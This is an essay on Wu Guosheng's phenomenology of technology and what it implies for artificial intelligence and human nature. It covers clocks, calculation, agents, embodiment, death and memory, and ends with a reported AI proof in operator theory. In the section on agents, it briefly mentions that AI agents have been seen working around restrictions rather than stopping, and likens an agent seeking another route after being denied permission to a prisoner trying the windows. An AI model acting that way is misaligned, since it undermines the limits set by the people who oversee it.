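# Wu Guosheng on artificial intelligence and human nature

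## Wu Guosheng and his account of technology

Wu Guosheng (吴国盛, born 1964) is a Chinese historian and philosopher of science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He writes on the history of Western scientific thought and on the phenomenology of technology. Phenomenology, the school of Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, is the philosophical study of how things appear in lived experience. Phenomenologists of technology study how devices enter people's lives and alter them. Wu's work bears on what makes humans the kind of beings they are and how much of that they owe to their own devices, questions that artificial intelligence (AI) has made pressing again. He formed most of his account before language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce language, came into wide use. His examples are clocks, phones, buildings and spacecraft.

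According to Peking University's *Wu Guosheng* (2020), Wu took a first degree in geophysics there in 1983 and a master's in philosophy in 1986. He received his doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 1998, and his dissertation, "Technology and Metaphysics", won a national prize three years later. He was a professor of philosophy at Peking University from 1999 to 2016. According to Tsinghua University's *The department of the history of science*, Tsinghua founded the department on 16 May 2017, with Wu as its first chair, and put it in charge of the university's Science Museum. Wu directs the museum, whose permanent home of about 6,000 square metres is expected to open in 2027, according to Zou (2025) in *Tsinghua building new home for science museum*.

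Tsinghua University's *Wu Guosheng* lists his books, beginning with *Greek Spatial Concepts* (1994). The most relevant here are *Lectures on the Philosophy of Technology* (技术哲学讲演录, 2009), *What Is Science* (什么是科学, 2016) and *Thoughts Rooted in History* (由史入思, 2018). The subtitle of the last traces a path from the intellectual history of science to a phenomenological philosophy of science and technology, which fairly describes how Wu argues. He takes a notion that modern people find obvious, such as empty space or useful knowledge, and asks when people began to think that way and what they gave up.

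### Against the neutral tool

In *Technology, Environment and Human Being*, an interview with a journal of landscape architecture, Wu (2013) rejects the view that technology is passive and neutral. On this view, a person with some purpose picks up a tool that serves it and is unchanged by using it. If that were right, a theory of human nature could leave tools out.

Wu replies that technology has a certain autonomy and a power to act (能动性, which the journal translates as "dynamism"), and that it reshapes people and their surroundings together. He adds that technology has always done this, although the effect was harder to notice before industrialisation. This makes his account a claim about human life in general rather than a complaint about modern machines, since humans have always depended on tools and techniques, which have formed them in turn. For Wu, industry changed the scale. The old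 Chinese tale of the Foolish Old Man who set out to move the mountains was a myth to people who thought they could only imitate and follow nature, but human technology has since become a geological force.

Wu doesn't define technology in one sentence in the interview, but he uses the term broadly, to include clocks, touchscreens, cheap Bauhaus housing, Ford's production line, and even the American national park, which he regards as a designed wilderness. Part of this breadth comes from Lewis Mumford, the American historian of cities and technology, whom Wu discusses at length. Mumford refused to equate technology with toolmaking. As Wu tells it, Mumford held that people worked metal into necklaces and rings before knives and ploughs, and domesticated flowers before barley, wheat or maize. On that account, early technique met no practical need and was the outward side of an inner self-cultivation.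 Wu offers no archaeological evidence for either claim, and the one about flowers especially needs it. Mumford's larger thesis, however, requires only that ornament, ritual and display belong to technology as fully as the plough does, not that they came first.

Here Wu comes closest to saying that humans lack a fixed nature and make themselves through technology. In the interview he attributes to Mumford, with evident admiration, the view that humans become human through technology. His own examples suggest a more moderate view. Wu explains the change from keyboards to touchscreens on phones by human nature, since moving a finger almost coincides with willing. The touchscreen therefore suited capacities people already had. Wu (2024), in *走向宇宙与安居大地* ("Moving Towards the Universe and Dwelling on the Earth"), likewise speaks of a human nature inclined to settle, which the idea of the earth can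 reawaken. So people do bring something to their tools, but what they make of it depends on the techniques they live with. This is enough to rule out the neutral-tool picture's assumption that users are already fully formed, but it doesn't make humans infinitely pliable.

Wu's second conclusion from the phone is that, because neither designers nor inventors can foresee what a new technology will bring about, it leads people as much as it serves them. This is a weaker argument against neutrality. Nobody can foresee everything that people will do with a length of rope, and rope may still be as neutral as any technology. To refute the view that technology is neutral, Wu needs a case in which a device changes what its users want.

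### The clock

In barely two sentences of the interview, Wu says that punctuality is a product of technology, because the technical logic of the clock led people to form the idea of being on time.

The clock serves the wish to be punctual very well, but it also had a large part in creating that wish. The neutral-tool view assumes that the wish came first. Someone who agrees to come at dawn, or after the milking, can keep people waiting, but nobody can say exactly how late they are. Once a clock hangs in the workshop where everyone can read it, lateness can be measured in minutes. An employer can deduct four minutes from wages, and a railway can build a timetable. After a generation or two, people feel ashamed of being late even when no one is checking, and they call a friend punctual in the way they would call her honest. By then they have a purpose, a standard for judging one another and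 a character trait that they could not have had in the same form before the clock.

People kept appointed hours long before mechanical clocks. Temples and monasteries called the faithful to prayer at set times, and a need for regular hours may have driven the search for better timekeepers. This is a reasonable objection to the strong claim that clocks created punctuality, and Wu does not supply the history that would answer it. It does little harm to the weaker claim that clocks changed what counts as being on time and how many people had to care. The weaker claim is enough to challenge the view that tools are neutral, because that view requires people's purposes to stay the same whatever tools they use. Wu describes the relation between people and their surroundings as a "dynamic association", which fits the mutual influence between clocks and human needs better than his remark about the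 clock, where the influence runs only from the clock to people.

In the 2024 article Wu extends the effects of timekeeping to the body. Modern people no longer rise and rest with the sun, and he thinks their bodies are out of balance as a result. He writes that people who live under modern technologies of time and space and neglect the sky must be psychologically unsound. He cites no study for this, and "must" is far too strong. But the passage shows that he thinks technology shapes sleep and mood as well as habits and ideas.

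Wu does not oppose machines themselves. Asked about the monotony of modern cities, he defends the plain housing of the Bauhaus, the German design school of the early twentieth century, arguing that in a time of scarcity pursuing a unique style would have been the greater evil. Ford gave ordinary people the freedom of the car, along with pollution and sameness. Wu objects to applying a single technical logic everywhere as the only solution, and he judges a way of life by whether it suits the people who live it, here and now. In a preface to Liu Zheng's book on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist of the body, he makes the related complaint that the ethics of technology has tied technology to ethics only through consequences and missed a deeper connection. This complaint follows from the example of the clock, because anyone who tallies good and bad results assumes that they and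 their standards stand outside the process.

### Heidegger and the history of the user

If the finished user is a fiction, Wu's 2024 article helps explain where it came from. The article is about whether humanity should head for space or settle down on earth, and it does not discuss the neutral tool by name. But in it Wu gives a history of the kind of person that the neutral-tool view requires, someone defined by their will who treats the world as material.

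Wu's account begins in late medieval theology. By stressing God's absolute power and freedom, the nominalists made human reason look weak and the order of the world insecure. Following the German historian of ideas Hans Blumenberg, Wu argues that people responded by relying on themselves. They could no longer trust that they knew the world as God made it, but they could know what they made. The fifteenth-century cardinal Nicholas of Cusa called man a second god, the creator of a world of concepts. Descartes held that the will, more than the intellect, makes humans like God, and on Wu's reading he also held that we truly understand a thing only when we can build it. These ideas lead readily to the view that the essence of a human being is will, and that the world matters only so far as people can represent and control it.

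In a November 2019 lecture, reported in Peking University's *"Science & Civilization" Series Lectures* (2020), Wu explained how Aristotle distinguished natural things from manufactured ones. A tree grows from a source within itself, whereas a table exists because of outside causes, and if someone buries it, it rots without producing new tables. Christianity then came to see the tree, too, as made by someone else. Nature lost its inner principle, investigators turned to experiment, and the aim of science shifted from truth to power.

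Wu takes his diagnosis of this result from Heidegger. Nihilism, in this sense, is the condition in which things have lost any being of their own. Heidegger traced it back to Plato and saw its modern form in the will to power, which treats things only as objects to conquer, calculate and arrange. On this analysis, trying to give a meaningless universe meaning by an act of will makes nihilism worse, because it confirms that the world has no meaning of its own. Wu's alternative is dwelling, another idea from Heidegger, which means living in a place as one's home. Heidegger's thesis of "being-in-the-world" holds that a human being is never a detached observer who then enters into relations with things. Wu reads this as an ecological idea, pointing out that the "eco" in ecology comes from the Greek word for house and that no species exists alone.

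Wu disagrees with Heidegger about how photographs of the earth from space affect people. In a 1966 interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, Heidegger said that pictures of the earth taken from the moon had frightened him, and that humanity was already uprooted, with only technical relations remaining. Wu finds the reaction overwrought. He writes that astronauts come home with a deep attachment to the earth and a stronger wish to protect it, and that people who have only seen the photographs feel something like reverence. The claim about astronauts can hardly be true of all of them, as Wu suggests, but his objection does not depend on that. If the photographs move even some people, technical relations are not all that remain. His view also fits his account of technology, in which a clock can change the people who live by it. A camera in orbit can change people too, and nothing in his account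 requires the change to be for the worse.

### Freedom and ren

In Wu's work, both technique and education form people, and each civilisation educates towards its own ideal of a human being. This thought runs through his work on Greek science. *What Is Science* addresses a Chinese public that, in his view, has confused science with useful technology. Wang (2021) reviewed the book for the journal *Science as Culture* in *Science as Technology*, taking up the question of what science means for the Chinese. Wu took part in a public dialogue the year the book appeared. The summary in Future Forum's *Jinsong, Wu Guosheng, and Wu Tong's Dialogue* (2016) describes science as the first embodiment of the Western humanistic spirit, with freedom at its centre. Wu developed the idea in lectures over the next few years.

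Peking University reports that Wu compared two ideals of humanity in the 2019 lecture. The Chinese ideal is ren (仁), benevolence or humaneness, which a person realises in relations with others. The Greek ideal is freedom, meaning self-government and self-sufficiency. Each ideal required its own kind of learning. Ren produced a culture of rites, in which Wu includes the Confucian classics, Tang and Song poetry and even Chinese astronomy, while freedom produced science. In a lecture at Wuhan University, reported in Shen's *Wu Guosheng* (2018), Wu called science a method by which the Greeks set out to "discipline free human nature".

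Wu argues that geometry can make people free, starting from Aristotle's ranking of knowledge. Experience teaches people that something works, and skill adds an understanding of why. Science ranks above both because its aim is knowledge for its own sake. The Greeks took geometry over from Egypt, where it was a technique for measuring, and turned it into pure deduction, which derives each truth from earlier ones without relying on the outside world. Someone working through a proof follows only reasons they can see for themselves, and this trains them in freedom. That is why Wu insists that Greek science was useless and had to be so.

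This is hard to reconcile with the thesis that humans become human through technology, because in Aristotle's ranking technical skill comes second, and knowledge without a use forms the free person. The two are compatible if "technology" has Mumford's wide sense, which covers any practice by which people cultivate themselves, including the work of Plato's pupils on their diagrams. The everyday sense of the word excludes such work, and Wu leaves the matter open in both the interview and the lectures.

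His explanation of the two ideals is also very coarse. He says that ethics came first in China because it was a settled farming society of families and acquaintances. The Greeks, in his account, prized the individual because they were migrants who dealt with one another by contract. But most Greeks farmed too, and the freedom of the citizen depended on slave labour. The contrast is better as a description of what educated men in each tradition admired than as an explanation of why.

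By 2024 Wu had become warier of the Greek side. Curiosity, he writes, always involves stepping out of one's place, as when Thales, the first Greek philosopher, fell into a pit while gazing at the stars. He says Western science followed that impulse until it was ready to leave the earth. In 2019 he had used the settled life to help explain what China had lacked, but by 2024 he was recommending it to everyone. He still holds freedom as an ideal but ties it to the body, arguing that only a being that others can confine could understand what it is to be free.

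## Whether AI continues human technology or breaks with it

No interview, talk or article by Wu devoted to AI has been found, so readers have to infer his argument from what he says about technology in general. His account of clocks and touchscreens suggests that AI is one more technique in a series that has always formed the people who use it, and he may well hold that view.

### What Wu has said about AI

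ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, by the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui (2023), describes the enthusiasm and fear that followed, and how some universities immediately banned students from using it to write essays. On 22 February 2023, Wu opened his department's spring seminar with a lecture on Copernicus. According to the department's yearbook, 清华大学科学史系's *2023 年科学史系年鉴* (2025), he asked what intellectual background had produced modern Western thought. The listeners' questions it records were about nihilism, the will and the philosophy of place.

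AI came up at the same seminar two years later, on 19 February 2025, when Wu presented his translation of Otto Neugebauer's *The Exact Sciences in Antiquity*. In the discussion, a student mentioned the use of AI to restore ancient texts, and Wu's colleague Shen Yubin urged historians of science to make good use of AI in their research. The minutes in 清华大学科学史系's *科学史系 2025 年年鉴* (2026) record that Wu commented on the discussion, but not what he said. The discussion was about how historians should work, which is only loosely related to human nature.

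Wu's other talks that year were about Copernicus again, Newton's first law and the thirtieth anniversary of his popular history of science. People around him have written about AI. His colleague Lu Bolin published a newspaper article on how AI presents nonsense as fact, and Tsinghua University's Department of the History of Science lists a review by the doctoral student Li Hongyu, "Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI". The third volume of the Tsinghua journal 清华科史哲 has an essay by Hu Yilin on humans and machines in the age of AI, which starts from Mumford, as Wu might. Wu's own essay in that volume is on the general history of science, and Hu's views can't be assumed to be his. It is not known whether Wu considers AI a threat, or to whom, or whether his view has changed.

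### The argument for continuity

His general account supplies much of an argument that AI extends the human technical condition and is not something alien to humans.

1. Humans have always depended on techniques, and techniques reshape the people who use them. (Wu states this in the 2013 interview.)
2. Technology has a power to act, and neither designers nor inventors can foresee what a new technology will bring about. (Wu states this in the same interview.)
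3. Techniques include aids to thought, such as numerals and tables, as well as physical tools. (Partly reconstructed. Wu follows Mumford in refusing to equate technology with toolmaking, but he does not draw up a list of this kind.)
4. People build AI out of earlier techniques, above all writing and computing, and train it on what people have written. (Reconstructed.)
5. Something that comes entirely out of human technique, and affects people as techniques always have, is not an alien other. (Reconstructed.)
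6. AI therefore extends the human technical condition. (Reconstructed.)

On the first two premises, every important technique has changed its users in ways nobody planned. This rules out one common reason for calling AI a break, which is that it changes its users in this way. The fourth premise is hard to dispute. Tang Shiqi (2026), a political scientist at Peking University, emphasizes it in *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* ("When Machines Begin to Think, How Should Humans Live with Them?"). He writes that AI gained its intelligence by learning from human achievements in language, and is therefore a mirror image of human intelligence.

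The fifth premise is the doubtful one, because something of human origin can still be an other. Children come from their parents and learn to speak from them, yet they grow into separate people with purposes their parents may dislike. We would not call a child alien or an extension of its parents. So even if the argument shows that AI did not come from outside human life, it does not settle whether people now have to deal with AI as another party.

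### From fingers to language models

Calculation is a good test of the argument, since people have used a series of devices for it over thousands of years. Suppose a school has hired 17 buses with 24 seats each, and 412 people want to travel. Someone counting on their fingers can keep track of only ten things and has to remember the rest. On an abacus the beads hold the running total, so the user can work out 17 × 20 = 340, add 17 × 4 = 68, and read off 408, but still carries out every step. A calculator does the multiplication, but the user has to know to multiply and then compare the result with 412. A language model can take the question in ordinary words, choose the operations, perform them and reply that the buses are four seats short. The user only has to notice that there is a question and decide whether to trust the answer.

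Up to a point, this looks like a gradual series in which each device takes over a little more of the work. The devices also change their users, as Wu would expect. For example, people with long practice on the abacus can calculate without one by picturing the beads.

Wu's seminar on Neugebauer offers a better example, in his own words or close to them. He reported that writing numbers with letters of the alphabet had held back Greek arithmetic, and he took this to show that language carries being and knowledge. The Greeks used unrelated letters for 3, 30 and 300. They wrote 3 × 4 = 12 as γ times δ makes ιβ, and 30 × 40 = 1,200 as λ times μ makes ͵ασ, so the notation doesn't show that the second result follows from the first. In modern numerals the same digits reappear with zeros after them, which makes the connection easy to see. If Wu is right about the Greeks, a way of writing affected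 which thoughts came easily to some very able mathematicians. This supports the third premise more strongly than anything in the 2013 interview, where his examples mostly concern habits and surroundings.

A language model, unlike a calculator, chooses the method. In *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI Thinks in Our Place"), Wang Meihua (2026), a journalist at the *People's Daily* overseas edition, puts the break at about this point. Wang argues that knotted cords, the abacus, the calculator and the search engine freed people from mental drudgery, whereas generative AI is the first technology to intervene directly in creation and critical thought and to try to replace them.

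People were handing over the choice of method long before AI, more than two thousand years ago, although they handed it to other people, through clay tablets. Wu told the seminar that the Babylonian tablets Neugebauer studied included tables, problems and step-by-step procedures. A scribe with such a tablet could get the right answer by a method somebody else had chosen. Later Babylonian astronomers predicted the movements of the sun and moon with zigzag functions, series of numbers that rise by a fixed amount to a maximum and then fall by the same amount to a minimum. Anyone who could add and subtract could continue the series without understanding the astronomy.

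The Babylonians had no device that could choose a method for a question nobody had prepared for. A procedure on a tablet is useful for the type of problem its author had in mind, and the scribe has to recognise that type. With a language model, this recognition also takes place outside the user's head. This is a large change, but the series has contained changes of this kind before, and the case for continuity is fairly good if we consider only calculation.

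### From tool to agent

In the calculation example, a person still asks the question and waits for the reply. AI agents fit the series less well because they carry out a task over many steps and decide on the steps as they go. Yang Qingfeng (2025), a professor at Fudan University's institute for technology ethics and the human future, bases an objection on such agents in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Inquiry"). He compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked without splitting apart. One crack is technical, between AI as a tool and AI as an agent. Another is philosophical, since an advanced agent becomes a subject of knowledge, something that knows rather than something people use to know. The third is ontological, and Yang links it to an "upgrading of existence". He thinks all three become fully visible once people encounter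 AI as a new agent and a new other.

Yang's target is narrower than the argument built from Wu's premises. Yang attacks the belief that narrow AI will pass smoothly into general intelligence and then into superintelligence. One version of that belief describes a steady progression from the programmable computer through machine learning and deep learning to models trained to follow instructions. Someone could agree with Yang that this progression has cracks and still hold that all of it belongs to human technology. But his first crack also matters for Wu, because the abacus, the calculator and the Babylonian table all lie on the tool side of it.

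Developers have seen AI agents work around a restriction instead of stopping, which supports Yang on this point. Zhu Konglin, in an interview with 人民日报 (2026), the *People's Daily*, likewise describes a shift from algorithms that passively follow commands to machines that actively decide, and gives the operation of equipment and first medical assessments as examples. Zhu also says that AI in itself is neither good nor evil and that the risk comes from how people and AI interact. This is close to the neutral-tool view and fits poorly with the claim that the machine now makes decisions.

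Wu is not known to have answered Yang, so his best reply has to be reconstructed. Wu says that the passive tool from which AI supposedly broke away never existed. He could therefore argue that technology always had a power to act, and that AI has only made this power impossible to overlook. He could then accept Yang's word "other" and dispute only "alien", using Tang's point that AI learned from human language to argue that this other has human origins.

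The second half of this reply is better than the first. "Power to act" is too broad a term if it applies equally to a clock and an AI agent. The clock changed people by showing the time, but it could not look for another way to reach a goal when someone blocked the first. When Wu says that inventors cannot foresee the results of their inventions, he is thinking of what a society does with a device over years. An agent can surprise its developers within an afternoon by what it does itself. Wu's account can accommodate this only if it distinguishes technology that redirects people from technology that also selects its own means, which it has not needed to do so far. With that distinction, AI continues earlier techniques in its origins and in how it changes people, but is new in how it behaves.

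### Whether technology can threaten the beings it forms

AI could continue earlier technology and still do harm. In *社会生产的自动化及其后果* ("The Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences"), Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), of Nanjing University, hold that AI is, in its mechanism, a further stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. They argue that automation has moved from making goods to making meaning, and they expect this to lead to a "transparent nihilism" in a society where people constantly watch one another and relationships bring pressure without closeness.

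Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, brings together the idea that technology is part of what constitutes human beings and the claim that advances in AI challenge how we understand ourselves. (Postphenomenology is an offshoot of phenomenology that concentrates on particular devices.) However, if no part of human nature is independent of technology, it is hard to see what AI could threaten. A new technique can change people whom earlier techniques made, but calling that change a loss seems to assume an original human nature that the theory denies.

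The difficulty is less serious than it looks, because upbringing forms people too, and a bad one harms them. Depending on something usually makes a person more vulnerable to it, as when someone who has learned a trade loses the use of their hands. To speak of harm, Wu needs a standard for judging one way of being formed worse than another, and he has at least two. He asks whether a way of life suits the people living it. He also admires the freedom the Greeks found in geometry, where people follow only reasons they can see for themselves.

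The school buses example shows what that second standard would mean for AI, although Wu does not apply it himself. A pupil who gets the correct answer from a language model without knowing why multiplication was the right method avoids some work but misses a small exercise in freedom. Wang Meihua makes a similar complaint, comparing this to eating a bun that someone else has already chewed, which provides nourishment but builds no muscle of one's own. People continued to study proofs after calculators took over multiplication, so how serious the problem is depends on how much people still work out for themselves, which neither Wu nor Wang measures.

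Pavanini's title points to another kind of threat, to how people see themselves. As Tang describes it, people had long believed that logical thought set them apart from other species, and he thinks AI has now overtaken the strongest human minds at it. Wu's 2023 lecture on Copernicus dealt with an older shock of the same kind. Wu disagreed with Freud's view that Copernicus had begun an age in which humans were no longer the centre of things. He cited the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood for the view that human dignity does not depend on having a large place in a small universe. He also argued that people became more self-centred after Copernicus, because they set out to replace God as the source of value.

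Wu did not apply this idea to AI in the lecture, but it would mean that humans need not be any less worthy if AI reasons better than they do. The greater danger would be how humans react. Tang asks whether humans can keep their position as rulers of the world, and Zhu wants a red line requiring AI always to serve people and never to dominate them. On Wu's analysis, such demands express the modern idea of the human being as will. At the department's seminar in May 2023, Li Hongyu drew a different aim from Heidegger, a free relation to technology in which people neither abolish it nor run away from it. This aim is attractive and probably closer to Wu's own sympathies. But the wish to keep control of machines that do things nobody asked them to do need not come from a metaphysics of the will, since someone who thinks humans hold no special rank in the universe could want it just as much.

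## Body, death, memory and thinking

If people are no less worthy when AI reasons better than they do, what sets them apart may be something other than reasoning. Writers on AI often propose four candidates: people have bodies, they die, they remember, and they think in a way that may differ from calculation. Machines might lack one of these because nobody has yet built a machine that has it, or because nobody could. No known text by Wu makes either claim about any of the four. He has touched on the body and thinking while discussing other subjects, but has said almost nothing about death or memory, so the arguments about those two have to come from other people.

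### A body that others can confine

Wu came closest to treating the body as essential in 2024, when he remarked that only a being that others can confine could understand freedom. A prisoner knows what a locked door means because it stops her from stretching her legs and visiting people. On this view, someone who had read every book on liberty but had never been stopped from going anywhere would lack the most important part of understanding it. If Wu is right, embodiment (perceiving, acting and understanding through a living body) is a condition for understanding at least one idea that he thinks is central to being human.

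Wu was not writing about machines, and it isn't obvious how his remark applies to them. Developers routinely confine AI systems by cutting off internet access, withholding passwords and running agents in closed test environments. An agent that is denied permission and looks for another route behaves a little like a prisoner trying the windows. Whether it understands confinement depends on whether confinement matters to it, which we can't tell from its behaviour alone. Wu's remark gives a reason to doubt that a language model understands freedom, but it doesn't show that only a being with a biological body could.

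Phenomenologists have a more general reason for caring about the body. Merleau-Ponty's best-known example is a blind man's cane. A man who has learned to use one feels the kerb at its tip, rather than inferring it from pressure on his palm. He perceives with his body, which can come to include the cane. This account suits Wu because it makes having a body and depending on techniques parts of the same condition. His observation about touchscreens describes something similar. But this account also means that nobody can defend what is distinctively human simply by contrasting the natural body with artificial devices.

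Guo Yike, a computer scientist and provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes what a language model misses by having no body. In *在碳硅纪元重新定义“生而为人”* ("Redefining 'Being Born Human' in the Carbon-Silicon Era"), an interview from August, Guo (2026) points out that infants get to know the world before they learn to talk. A language model starts with language and works back to some understanding of the world, so Guo calls it a bookworm growing up in reverse. He says it doesn't know that fire is hot, but it knows that "fire" is closely related to "burning", "warmth" and "danger". Human thought also depends on the body, emotions and social life, which language models still lack. Guo thinks they need a world model as well as language, so he treats the lack as a fact about current models.

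Engineers can give a machine cameras, pressure sensors and hands. On Guo's account, embodied intelligence means acting on the world to shrink the gap between prediction and observation, and a robot arm already does that when it reaches for a cup, misses and corrects its grip. It doesn't follow that the arm has a body in Merleau-Ponty's sense, or that it feels pain when it touches a stove. The German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs (2021) defends people's understanding of themselves as self-aware, responsible beings against their habit of modelling themselves on machines. His warning applies here, since bodily life reduced to prediction and correction is easy to build only because the reduction leaves out most of what a person experiences when burned.

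### What follows from death

Wu is not known to have claimed that mortality separates people from machines. The obvious place to look for his account of finitude, the limits of a human life in time, power and knowledge, is *Ideas of Time* (时间的观念), which Tsinghua University dates to 1996, though a study of the concept of time need not contain a view of death. According to Future Forum, he has studied several concepts, including nature, the universe, time and space.

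Other people do make that claim, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows.

1. Something is at stake for a being only if it can lose what it cannot get back.
2. Anyone who will die has limited time, and every choice uses some of it up for good. A woman who spends her thirties nursing her father cannot also spend them at sea.
3. A being that could never die could put everything off and make good every loss, so it would have nothing at stake.
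4. Machines do not die, because their operators can copy them, save their state and start them again.
5. Nothing is therefore at stake for a machine.
6. Real thinking requires a stake in the outcome, so machines do not really think.

The claim that an immortal could make up for every loss is doubtful. In Greek myth, Demeter and her daughter Persephone are both immortal, yet when Hades carries Persephone off, Demeter is so distraught that she lets the crops fail. She gets her daughter back for only part of each year. Mortals made up the story, and perhaps they could imagine a goddess's grief only by modeling it on their own. Still, the story makes sense, which is enough to show that an immortal being could have something to lose.

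Being able to end doesn't give a thing a stake either. If the only copy of a model is on one disk and the disk burns, the model is gone for good, but a company couldn't give a model something to live for by deleting its backups. And if a machine's immortality consists only of backups, it comes from how operators look after their files and isn't part of the nature of machines.

In *Being and Time*, Heidegger distinguished dying from merely coming to an end. He says that animals perish, whereas a human being lives in relation to its own death. Pellecchia (2025) builds on this account in *The Future of AI*. Heidegger called death "the possibility of the absolute impossibility of Dasein", Dasein being his word for the kind of being that humans are. Someone else can do my job or finish my book, but nobody can take over my dying. Death individuates a person in the sense that, when I face this,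 I see my life as mine and stop living simply as people in general live.

Pellecchia thinks Heidegger's account of death is too solitary. Following the philosopher Paul-Louis Landsberg, he argues that people discover what their own death means through the death of someone they love. Because a mourner shares a "we" with the dying person, she goes from knowing that everyone dies to knowing that she will die too. This improves on Heidegger because it explains how people who don't already brood on death come to know that they will die. Pellecchia then adds mortality to the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's definition of humans as symbol-making animals. He treats burial, which binds the living to the dead, as the model for every other symbol.

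He tests the idea on a case from South Korea. Jang Ji-sung lost her daughter Nayeon to illness in 2017. Two years later she put on a virtual-reality headset and met a simulation of the girl in a park. The simulated Nayeon told her mother she wasn't sick any more, lay down to sleep and turned into a butterfly. Pellecchia objects that this farewell, with no body and no grave, covered up the death it was supposed to mark. In his view, the stored data preserve nothing of the unique person. He fears that such replicas could end the human way of being mortal even if people go on dying.

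One meeting in a headset is weak evidence for such a large change. Pellecchia accepts that the replica comforted Jang, and a mother can visit both a simulation and a grave. Kyoto University's *Death may suggest we belong to a broader whole* (2025) describes a more moderate position, held by the researcher Shisei Tei, who often sees AI changing how people grieve and remember, while death stays inevitable. Wu's broad notion of technology suggests another reply. If ritual is a kind of technology, as he and Mumford hold, a funeral is already a technique for dealing with the dead, and the headset is a newer one. Researchers could find out which helps more by asking mourners.

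Pellecchia doesn't argue that machines cannot think, and the argument from death wouldn't show that they can't. A four-year-old may not know that she will die, but she can count, guess what her brother is hiding and work out how to reach the biscuits. If thinking required a relation to one's own death, she couldn't think. Heidegger and Landsberg describe how people come to lead a life as their own. Their account is a good reason to say that a machine doesn't live as humans do, but it doesn't establish how well the machine thinks.

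The work that living things do to stay alive may be a better source of stakes. Guo starts from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's idea that an organism keeps itself in order by drawing on its surroundings, against the general drift towards disorder. A sparrow that stops eating soon dies. Guo extends the idea to machines, which he thinks can also maintain order through feedback. But a thermostat uses feedback to hold a room at 20 degrees, and nothing is at stake for it if the room gets cold. A language model doesn't keep its own servers cool or pay for their electricity, because people do that for it. An artificial system that had to keep itself going would be a harder case, so here too the difference looks like one of fact.

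### Storing and remembering

Since at least Plato, people have worried about external memory, the memory they keep in writing, pictures, archives or machines. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king tells the god who invented writing that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves. Wu makes the same kind of point about the clock, that a device changes the people who use it.

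Wu's complaint depends on a difference between storing and remembering. A stored photograph of a wedding stays the same until someone deletes it or the disk fails. A guest who remembers the wedding recalls it as part of her own past and from her present point of view, so the best man's joke sounds different to her after the couple divorce. She has also forgotten the seating plan but remembers the quarrel about it, and this selection is part of what makes her memory a story rather than a list.

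Language models fit neither description neatly. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers rather than saving copies of texts, yet the trained model can reproduce some passages word for word, while it garbles others. Some chat services also keep notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. These notes are storage, and they don't by themselves make an earlier conversation part of the model's past in the way that the wedding is part of the guest's past.

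Husserl thought that even hearing a melody requires a kind of memory, because the listener has to hold on to the notes just heard while expecting the next. Wu Chengcheng of Shandong University takes up this idea in *Will Philosophers Be Replaced*, and finds support in Husserl for training on very large amounts of data. Wu Chengcheng holds that the challenge for ChatGPT is to build a model of the world and a structure of time that can flow. Engineers might meet that challenge, so this is not an argument that machines could never remember.

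The effect on the person who relies on external memory is easier to see. A doctor with a good reference database doesn't have to remember every drug interaction, but she has to know when to look one up, and she knows that because of what she once memorized. If her clinic installs software that screens every prescription, she may no longer need to know even when to look. Her patients are probably safer on most days, but when the software is wrong, she may no longer know enough to notice.

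Tang calls this something like a trap. He thinks people are still ahead of AI in intuition, but intuition comes only from long study and thought. People therefore have to keep learning what a machine could tell them at once, although the effort looks pointless. Guo expects education to move from passing on knowledge to training judgement, above all the ability to know what one does and doesn't know. The doctor's case suggests that teachers can't easily separate knowledge from judgement, since her judgement came from what she had learned.

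Societies rely on external memory as well. Wang Tao (2023), in *大語言模型時代歷史書寫的路徑與局限* ("Paths and Limits of Historical Writing in the Age of Large Language Models"), traces the recording of history from word of mouth through inscriptions and paper to digital technology. Introducing the article, the editor of the Macao journal 澳門理工學報 summarizes Wang's worry that language models look friendly to memory but have a paradoxical relation to forgetting, and leave memory no room to develop over time. A family's story of how a grandfather emigrated illustrates the risk. Each generation retells it, drops what no longer matters and argues about the rest. If every grandchild gets the same fluent summary from a machine, the retelling may stop. A mistake in the summary could also prompt a new argument about the story, but that depends largely on whether the family still talks.

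### Thinking by another mechanism

Wu has made no known claim about what AI cannot do, but other Chinese writers have described its limits. On 24 July 2026 Wang Meihua wrote that AI is good at generalising from what is known and piecing it together, but cannot create something out of nothing. In August Tang wrote that AI had overtaken people in logic but was still far behind in creativity. By creativity he means going beyond logic to grasp the root of a matter all at once, or 见识 (jianshi, roughly "insight").

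On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" in Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026). The problem concerns linear operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into a vector in the same space while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves anything out of it. In a complex space of any finite dimension above one, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones (the zero vector alone and the whole space), because it always maps some line into itself.

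In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may map no line into itself. The shift operator, which turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), is an example, though it does have an invariant subspace, the sequences that begin with 0. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. (A bounded operator stretches no vector by more than a fixed factor. The standard example of such a space consists of the complex sequences whose squared sizes have a finite sum.) Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

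Claude had predecessors, since the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators of this kind on other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier. But human mathematicians have predecessors too, so if creating something out of nothing means working without any, people can't do it either. Wang Meihua wrote that AI couldn't create something out of nothing, but little more than four months later an AI did, in the sense that it found something nobody had found before.

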